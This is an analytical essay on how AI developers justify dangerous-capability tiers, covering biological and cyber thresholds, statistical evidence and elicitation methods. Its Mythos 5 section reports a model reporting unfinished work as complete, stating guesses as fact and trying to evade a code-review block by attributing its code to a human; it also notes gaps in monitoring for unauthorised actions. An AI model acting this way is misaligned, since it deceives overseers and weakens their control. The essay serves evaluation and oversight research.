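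A model report should state which of these safeguards the tier required and which were working on the day of release. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the tier had any effect. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains. A company that only follows a prescribed set could put every safeguard in place without checking whether the result was safe enough.

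The Code calls for estimates of probability and severity, although terms such as "unlikely" and "high impact" are acceptable. Numbers make the comparison clearer. Suppose the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing €1 billion is 2% without the company's model and would be 4% with the model but no safeguards. The unprotected model would add €20 million a year in expected damage (2% of €1 billion). Safeguards would reduce that to €5 million if they prevented three quarters of the added attacks, or €10 million if they prevented only half. A single figure for the remaining risk would not show how much that risk depends on the safeguards.

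OpenAI's report on Astra includes parts of such a comparison. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of a security flaw). With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI presents these figures to show that defenders can still use the model, but they also show how much ability the standard safeguards hold back. They don't cover disguised harmful requests, which OpenAI tested separately with jailbreaks. Two days before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in those tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

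The biological safeguards also leave a gap. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers a model does give can vary considerably in risk. OpenAI also discloses weaknesses in its monitoring for unauthorised actions. The monitor does not cover one of the developer interfaces for Astra. On another, it can raise alerts for certain requests but cannot automatically pause the conversation. A harmful action may also take place before the monitor intervenes. None of these figures is an estimate of how likely severe harm is, but together they help a reader judge the risk.

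The final step is to decide whether to proceed, which Measure 4.2 allows only if the company judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The imaginary company might release its model but send cyber requests from unverified users to a weaker one, as METR suggests. Its report should name who made the decision and describe the evidence they had, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the people who assessed the risk agreed with those who approved the release. In Astra's case, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided. Both had an internal report on safeguards that contains details the public version omits.

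### A tier defined by comparison

METR defines its biological tier in words, without a score. A model in this tier gives non-experts expert guidance and significantly improves their chances of making or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models might have reached a similar tier (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively). METR presumes that a new model that performs about as well as these on biological benchmarks has reached the tier too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise.

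This errs on the side of safety, and a small developer can run the benchmarks without paying for a laboratory study. The weakness is that the three companies had established only that their models might be dangerous. If all three were too cautious, every later model with similar scores would also be put in too high a tier, and a long list of models in the same tier would look like much more evidence than it is.

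Comparison also becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. Two models that both answer nearly every question correctly may have very different abilities beyond the test. A new model that matches the older one is then at least roughly as capable, but it could still be more dangerous. A report that relies on comparison should therefore name the earlier model, give both sets of scores, confirm that the testers used the same methods and describe what evidence would overturn the result.

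Anthropic has made such comparisons in its own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. A reader may have to go back through more than one report to find the model that Anthropic tested most fully.

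### Applying a tier as a precaution

In a precautionary designation, a developer assigns a model to a tier because it can't rule out that the model has reached that tier. Evidence about weapons is slow and expensive to collect, so a developer that waited for proof might release the model without the safeguards it needed. The burden of this precaution falls mainly on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses to answer.

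According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people trying to acquire biological weapons, and added expert testing and questions on virology. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that its third safety level, ASL-3, was meant to address, so it released the model in 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT agent later that year.

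By 2026 Anthropic had replaced that tier with CB-1, its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had "likely crossed" this threshold. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. It also used the word "treat" for Sonnet 5.5.

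The word "treat" leaves open whether Anthropic thinks these models can actually give that help. The safeguards are the same either way, but the answer matters to anyone who wants to know how dangerous the models are, and to governments that might plan around it. A company that carries a precautionary tier forward to a new model should say whether the evidence has become stronger or it has simply kept the earlier decision.

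OpenAI was more explicit about Astra's biological tier, which it also assigned as a precaution. It ran four tests related to High, the tier for models that give novices meaningful help with known threats. It based the thresholds for three tests on the 80th percentile of expert scores and the threshold for the fourth on the most common expert answers.

| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
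|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. It isn't clear why three passes out of four were enough, or whether two would have been. Because OpenAI published the individual results, readers can at least see that the evidence was mixed and that the company chose stronger safeguards despite the doubt.

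### How Astra came to be rated Critical

Astra's cyber rating began as a precaution and became a positive finding within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, though it had only preliminary test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including during training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The positive finding came on 1 September, two days before the release.

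The order of events matters because a Critical model needs safeguards during development. If OpenAI had waited for the final assessment, its staff would have worked with Astra for another 25 days under weaker controls. A report on a precautionary tier should say when the company first had doubts and when it reached its conclusion, so readers can check how quickly the safeguards followed.

A model can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws, as OpenAI described in its announcement, but the model must be able to do this for flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

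OpenAI started with benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

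The most direct evidence came from a test in which OpenAI experts gave Astra real software to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to exploit a hardened operating system and gain higher privileges than an ordinary user has.

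Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI reports these results next to its own without explaining why they differ. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's own experts, who let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once, may have given it more time and computing power.

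OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable but open to dispute. Working attacks on current software are much better evidence than benchmark scores, but the threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI describes successful expert-led attacks on only two. OpenAI gives no score or number of targets at which a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity, so the designation is a judgement about how far a few successes would extend to other systems.

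News coverage also confused OpenAI's capability rating with the remaining risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had rated the model's capability and concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes those safeguards, which included encrypted copies of the model and alignment tests it had to pass before internal use. A report could prevent much of this confusion by stating the tier and the remaining risk in the same sentence.

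### Fixed thresholds or overall judgement

Companies disagree about how much to rely on numerical thresholds. METR found in December 2025 that xAI and Magic, which develops coding models, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Anthropic has moved towards overall judgement. According to *Section 2*, it placed less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds from Mythos Preview onwards, as the model reached the top of many of the company's tests. OpenAI uses numerical thresholds for biology and expert judgement for Critical cyber capability in the same report.

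The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that a company chooses it before it knows the result. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has spent a lot of money on it and has competitors to worry about, but a number it published six months earlier is difficult to reinterpret. Outsiders can also check whether a score is above the threshold without trusting the company's experts.

But thresholds become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two of the cyber tests it had used for its High tier because recent models do too well on them. It is also replacing some of its biological tests, and calls the new thresholds preliminary. Each replacement lets the company choose a convenient threshold, even if it doesn't intend to. A model can also pass a test for reasons that have little to do with danger, as Astra's recall of an old flaw shows.

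Overall judgement lets a company use evidence that doesn't fit on a scale. A working attack on a current browser conveyed more about Astra than any benchmark score could have. But judgements get harder to defend as models approach a tier. In its report on *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that CB-2 had not been crossed, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the next Mythos model, points out that Anthropic's finding depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Outsiders can't easily repeat those evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that the decision process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

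Safeguards should probably apply automatically when a model crosses a numerical threshold. Experts could still assign a higher tier on other grounds, as OpenAI did with Astra, but would need strong, published evidence to assign a lower one. METR's biological tier works this way, since benchmark scores create a presumption that only better evidence can overturn. This approach would sometimes impose safeguards on models that don't need them, but that is usually a smaller and more reversible mistake than releasing a dangerous model without them.

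The two approaches call for different disclosures. A company that relies on a fixed threshold should publish the threshold, the date it was set and why it chose that number. It should give the score with its range of error and explain how it treated refusals and possible leaks of test questions into the training data. It should also state in advance what happens when some scores are above the threshold and others are below it. If it has replaced a test since its last report, it should give results on both tests where it can, as OpenAI did for two of its biological tests.

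A company that relies on judgement has more to explain. Its report should list the evidence for and against the chosen tier, including any contrary results from outside testers, and identify which evidence mattered most. It should name the people or body that made the judgement, record any serious disagreement and state how confident they were. Most usefully, it should describe a result that would have led them to choose a different tier. If the company can't describe one, readers have good reason to doubt that the tests influenced the decision much.

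## How to show that a tier has not been reached

When a company assigns a model to a tier, it also claims that the model has not reached the next tier up. That claim needs its own evidence because it lets the company leave out the stronger safeguards. A company could truthfully write that it had found no sign of dangerous capability whether it had spent two months looking or had never run a weapons test. Readers can tell which is the case only if they know how a dangerous model would have performed in the tests and how this one did.

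### Rule-out and rule-in thresholds

The clearest way to show that a model has not reached a tier is to set a rule-out threshold before the test and show that the model scored below it. A low score can rule out a capability only if the test is easier than the real task, because a model that fails the easy version will presumably fail the hard one. A high score can rule in a capability only if the test is about as hard as the real task and covers the parts that matter. Few tests meet both conditions. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a company uses a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems. The company and an outside body agree beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence for it, and the company would have to test further.

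Suppose a company gives its model 60 questions about growing and handling viruses. Human experts score 40% on average. The company has set its rule-out threshold at 25% and its rule-in threshold at 50%.

| Model's score | What the company may conclude from this test |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, provided the testers drew out its full ability |
| 25% to 50% | The test does not settle the question |
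| Above 50% | Strong evidence that the model has the capability |

The model answers 20 questions correctly and scores 33%. The company may report that the model scored below the expert average and that the test was inconclusive. It must not write that the model "remained below the threshold", because most readers would take this to mean that the company had ruled the capability out. It also must not conclude that the model has the capability. Unless it has better evidence from elsewhere, it should write that it can't rule the tier out, and then either test further or apply the tier as a precaution.

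The expert average doesn't support the stronger claim. If the tier concerns help for novices, a model can give significant help while knowing less than an expert.

The company also has to allow for chance. With only 60 questions, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 46%. If the model answered 14 correctly, a score of 23%, the range would still reach about 35%. The whole range would fall below 25% only if the model got eight or fewer right. A careful company therefore compares the top of the range, not just the score, with the rule-out threshold.

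A model can also score below a threshold for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a long task on planning how to acquire a virus. The model scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. It did not treat the lower score as a real loss of ability.

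### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers ask a model 30 times to break into a protected system, and it fails every time. The observed success rate is 0%, but a model that occasionally succeeds could also fail 30 times in a row.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the company sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

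(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 9.5%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. A rough shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives 10% here. To bring the bound below 1%, the company would need 299 failures in a row.

Whether 9.5% is low enough depends on what an attacker could do with repeated attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have about a 21% chance of failing all 30 tests. An attacker who ran the same model 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success, and would know at once which attempt had worked. In biology, where each failed attempt might take weeks of laboratory work, a 5% success rate would be much less useful.

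The attempts must also be independent. If the testers used ten tasks and allowed three attempts at each, the model might fail all three attempts at a task for the same reason. In the worst case, the company would effectively have only ten results, and the upper bound would be about 26%. A report that gives "0 out of 30" should therefore also give the number of different tasks.

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test and to the way the testers ran the model. With better tools or instructions, the same model might succeed half the time, and the bound would not reflect that.

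### "No effect found" and "no effect"

Studies with human participants can be misread in the same way. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure, completion of the whole series of tasks. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

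Success was so rare in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, so a company should not cite it as proof that such models don't help novices. In an analysis they chose after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

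Whether such a result can rule out a tier depends on how large an effect the tier requires. If the tier began where a model triples a novice's chance of success, the interval would be evidence that these models fell short. If it began at a doubling, the trial could not settle the question, because 2 lies well inside the interval. Before the trial begins, a company should therefore state the smallest effect that would concern it. It should also be cautious about applying the result to newer models, since a trial of mid-2025 models doesn't measure how much a model released a year later would help.

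### Strong scores without an explanation

The leading companies' reports of spring 2025 often lacked any such link between results and conclusions. That June, Zach Stein-Perlman examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 models in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the models often scored well and the companies didn't explain why those scores were safe, or what result would have changed their conclusions.

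OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with known biological threats, which would have put them in its High tier. It ran four biology tests on o3. OpenAI thought scores on one were approaching the maximum, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain how it could tell that o3 was close to the High tier and not already in it.

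Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its weapons tier because "it does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This is a weak reason, because a model that helps only some of the time, or with only part of a stage, could still greatly help someone who is stuck. DeepMind also didn't define how consistent or complete the help would have to be.

The Claude 4 report listed thresholds for many biology tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had decided the outcome. Stein-Perlman considered two of the thresholds absurd. He also noticed that Anthropic had previously described one biology benchmark as too saturated to rule anything out, meaning that models already scored too close to the maximum. The Claude 4 report placed Anthropic's models below the threshold on that benchmark without repeating the warning.

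The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI concluded that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. It didn't say what score would have been sufficient. For one group of network tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had passed two of the three tests. Anthropic gave a good reason for using another group of hacking challenges to rule out danger. Real systems are usually harder to attack, so a model that can't consistently solve the challenges is unlikely to help attackers much. Stein-Perlman also accepted that DeepMind's low cyber scores were evidence of safety, even without a stated threshold.

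In these examples, the published results were not enough for readers to reach the companies' conclusions, though this doesn't show that the models were dangerous. In one case, outsiders later supplied some of the missing information. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report included six chemistry and biology tests, on which DeepMind had compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

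One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test than Gemini took, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should. Even so, the added scores show that Gemini performed about as well as experts, or better, whereas the report without them showed only that it had improved on its predecessors. DeepMind therefore needed to explain why the model remained below the tier. There may have been a good explanation, for instance that multiple-choice questions measure little of what laboratory work requires, but readers needed to see it.

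Before publishing this second study, Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team the assessment of its own report and considered any disagreements. No commenter under the forum version of Stein-Perlman's post (2025) says they are replying for a company. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that existing tests overstate how useful a model would be in practice because they don't require it to remember things over long periods or keep learning. But he couldn't see why, on that view, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

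His defence is reasonable but incomplete. If a test greatly overstates real ability, a company can set a high threshold for concern, but it then has to present evidence of the overstatement. Otherwise it could explain away any score.

### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic explained much more in its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

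Both findings can be true because CB-2 requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. A model could make an expert team much faster and more likely to succeed without replacing its experts.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three pairs produced better and more feasible plans than any pair with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

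This result is striking but uncertain. If specialist knowledge made no difference, pairs without a specialist would still take the top two places by luck one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Because all six pairs used the model, the exercise also can't show how much better specialists would have done than the others without the model.

Other results supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 did better than Anthropic's earlier models at predicting which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and it remained accurate when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data. Several experts reported that the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

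Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that Mythos 5 was still below CB-2. The first was "weak open-ended ideation and design capabilities". The model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. The second was "poor strategic judgment". The model carried out plans containing flaws it had noticed, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan.

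The model's lack of new ideas is a good reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the tier, because inventing a weapon requires them and reviewers saw the same weakness in several different exercises. Its invented citations and its tendency to lose track of requirements in long sessions are weaker reasons, because Anthropic itself expected that better prompts and tools could reduce both. Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it couldn't test the model's designs in a laboratory. The absence of those tests isn't evidence that the model falls short of the tier, since the designs might have worked.

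Anthropic also used different presumptions for its two weapons tiers. It would have placed Mythos 5 in CB-1, its tier for known weapons, unless it found compelling evidence that the model didn't belong there. For CB-2, it had mixed evidence and thought the model was near the threshold, but placed it below. Under the presumption used for CB-1, Mythos 5 would probably have counted as CB-2. Anthropic's reasons support the claim that it had not shown that the model reached CB-2, but they are weaker support for the claim that the model was below that tier.

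The decision had less effect on the public release because Anthropic added new filters for advanced biology to Fable 5, the version for general use. But filters don't protect against theft, and Anthropic thought a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2.

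### Mythos 5 and the speed of research

Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, which a model can cross either by replacing the company's researchers or by dramatically speeding up progress.

Anthropic wrote that the model "does not seem close" to being able to substitute for its research staff. The company drew on extensive internal use and published examples from a sample of 886 everyday tasks. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In nine it tried to get around a block, once by trying to attribute its code to a human colleague so that the change would need one approval instead of two.

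These examples are useful because a reader can judge how serious the mistakes are, and the mistakes make full replacement hard to believe. The examples would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had given a comparable error rate for its human staff. Anthropic also used Claude to search for the mistakes, so the counts may be too low.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of progress that it could attribute to AI. Part of its evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic reasoned that if AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, each new model should rise further above the earlier trend. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, both about equally far above that trend.

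That reasoning is sound, but one new model isn't enough to test it well. The two scores differ by 2.4 points, and each has an uncertainty range more than six points wide, so a moderate change of pace could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic also needs other evidence to work out how much of any change is due to AI, because the index measures how capable the models are.

It relied on internal measurements for that claim and, citing competition, has published only some of them. METR saw some unpublished results from Anthropic's monitoring for research acceleration when it reviewed the same kind of claim in the company's February Risk Report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Most readers have to trust such results without seeing them.

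Before Mythos 5 was released, METR also tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. METR's judgment supports Anthropic's finding on replacement better than Anthropic's finding on speed, because a model could double the pace of research while people still directed every project.

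Anthropic had once used a set of automated research tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all but one of these tasks, so Anthropic wrote that the set no longer provided evidence that the model fell short. Stein-Perlman had found this kind of warning missing a year earlier.

By November, the finding on speed had become harder to defend. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He wrote that a few days earlier METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three.

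The estimate concerned a different internal model, though Mowshowitz thought the two were reasonably close in capability. Faster research also doesn't necessarily double the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power too. Even so, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 does not rule out a doubling. Anthropic had called its own assessment uncertain, and "we cannot rule this out" would have described the evidence better than a finding that the model was below the threshold.

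### Arguing from an earlier model

If a company has good evidence that one model is below a tier, it can argue that a weaker model must be below it too, without starting the assessment again. Anthropic used this argument to place Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold for automated research, because the model was "less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation".

Comparing a model with a stronger one can show that it is below a tier only if the stronger model is also below that tier. In 2025, Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it had not ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the tier. As AI Lab Watch noted, a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still have dangerous capabilities.

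Appendix 2 of the EU Code contains a stricter version of the argument. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it can compare it with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its report in the AI Office's hands. The company must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

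- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of both general ability and the ability relevant to the risk.
- It has no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

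The Code's benchmark condition covers every relevant score but allows minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. This matters because a model can be weaker on average but stronger in one dangerous area. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. That sentence alone would not meet the condition, although a table of the individual scores might.

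Equal scores can also hide a real difference if the test is too easy. On one version of a virology test, OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio, the test's developer, used a harder version that required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company that relied on the easier version would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

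If the comparison succeeds, the Code no longer requires the company to use independent outside evaluators for that risk or to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model. Readers may therefore learn the least about models that are judged safe mainly because of an earlier assessment.

The cutoff date is the weakest part of the rule, because a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody put it through the full assessment. Newer reference models need that assessment, which helps prevent a long chain of models that are each slightly more capable than the last.

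If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time when companies release several models a year. For example, if Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, it would also have to reconsider any model it had placed below that threshold by comparison with Mythos 5. A report that uses this argument should state how far below the tier the reference model was and list every test on which the new model did better.

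### Results that would overturn the conclusion

Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports from 2025 described a result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic came closest, with thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how the results of those tests would combine to put a model in a higher tier.

The gap remained in November 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered it. In one of Anthropic's exercises, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in the time allowed without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. But graders had never given a report in these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

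The feasibility score would make a natural trigger. Anthropic could have written that it would treat CB-2 as reached if teams without a specialist produced plans that independent experts rated at 7 out of 10 or higher. Readers could have argued that 7 was too high, and they would have known which result to look for in the next report.

A useful condition for reconsidering describes something that could realistically happen. Any company would reconsider if its model caused a catastrophe, so that condition isn't useful. The virology company described earlier could say that it would no longer consider the tier ruled out if the model scored above 25% with better tools, if outside testers got a higher score than its own staff did, or if a trial showed that the model doubled novices' success. If it chose these conditions only after seeing the scores, readers should trust them less.

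Staff who know that the limit is 25% may stop trying to improve a score of 24%, or may prefer an easier way of marking the answers. This is one reason for companies to be wary of committing publicly to a threshold, but their staff know the threshold whether or not it is published. Publication lets outsiders notice when a company changes its threshold or reports scores just below it several times in a row. The company can also keep the questions private, so that models can't learn the answers in training, and give the threshold to an independent body before testing begins.

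Disclosure could also help people who want to build weapons. A detailed threshold might reveal which step a company considers hardest, or where its model has become most useful. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but a percentage on a general virology test reveals very little. McCaslin and colleagues show how a company can remove the dangerous parts of a test question and still be informative. In their invented example, they hide the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but give the length of the missing passages and state that the question is of about average difficulty. If even the threshold is too sensitive to publish, the company can publish an attestation instead.

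Companies may also worry that a fixed condition will force them into a bad decision when the evidence is complicated. Reed and colleagues propose that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than it expects, and revise that set as it learns more. The set would not be binding. A company that gets such a result could still decide that the tier has not been reached, but it would then have to explain why it no longer considers that evidence alarming.

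## How the way a model is tested changes its measured capability

A threshold such as 25% or 7 out of 10 means little unless readers know how the testers ran the model. The same model can score near zero with one set of instructions and tools and near the maximum with another. The methods for drawing out more ability all require money or staff time, and companies have often skipped some of them.

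### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

In 2024, Meta published a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. In one group of tests, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input run past the memory a program has reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in Meta's paper, at 5%.

Meta had shown each model the program's code and asked for an answer in a fixed format, so the model could not write out its reasoning or test its answer. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests with a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run scripts, watch the program in a debugger and have its answers checked automatically. They also varied the number of attempts, so readers can see how much each change contributed.

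| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |

The tools helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than the extra attempts did. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, gained almost nothing from the tools on a single attempt, because smaller models struggle to make a long series of tool calls without a mistake. A scaffold that suits a strong model can therefore understate a weaker model's capability.

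Flash also scored low partly because Meta's prompt never said that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72%. The change took almost no extra compute, but somebody had to read the model's attempts to find out what the prompt was missing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking the same question in several ways, so that a score doesn't depend on one phrasing. Testers can also go too far and put part of the solution in the prompt, but that wasn't a problem here, since a real attacker would know that they wanted to exploit a flaw.

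Better elicitation can't fix a faulty test. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many problems in a second group, where the model had to crash a program, had an unintended shortcut. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76% to 55%. They also thought models needed to improve substantially before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta may have been right that the models of 2024 weren't dangerous, but a score of 5% wasn't evidence of that.

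Every model in the table is long out of date, but scaffolds still make a large difference. MLE-Bench measures how often a system would have won a medal across 75 machine learning competitions. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) lists two published results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a 24-hour limit: 50.7% with the Kapso scaffold and 64.4% with Famou-Agent 2.0. Each team used its own settings, and the hardware for the Kapso result isn't given, so differences in computing power may explain some of the gap.

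Using the same scaffold makes comparisons between different companies' models fairer. But someone who wants to know what one model can do for a customer or an attacker should look at its score with the best scaffold that customer or attacker could use.

A good scaffold can take skilled engineers a long time to build, and they may have to adapt it for each kind of task and each new model. A company that puts this effort into its coding product but not into its tests for weapons-related capabilities will measure its model's commercial abilities much more accurately than its dangerous ones.

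### Several attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A tester who allows one attempt will therefore miss this ability 90% of the time, while one who allows ten will miss it about 35% of the time. Ten attempts need about ten times the computing power.

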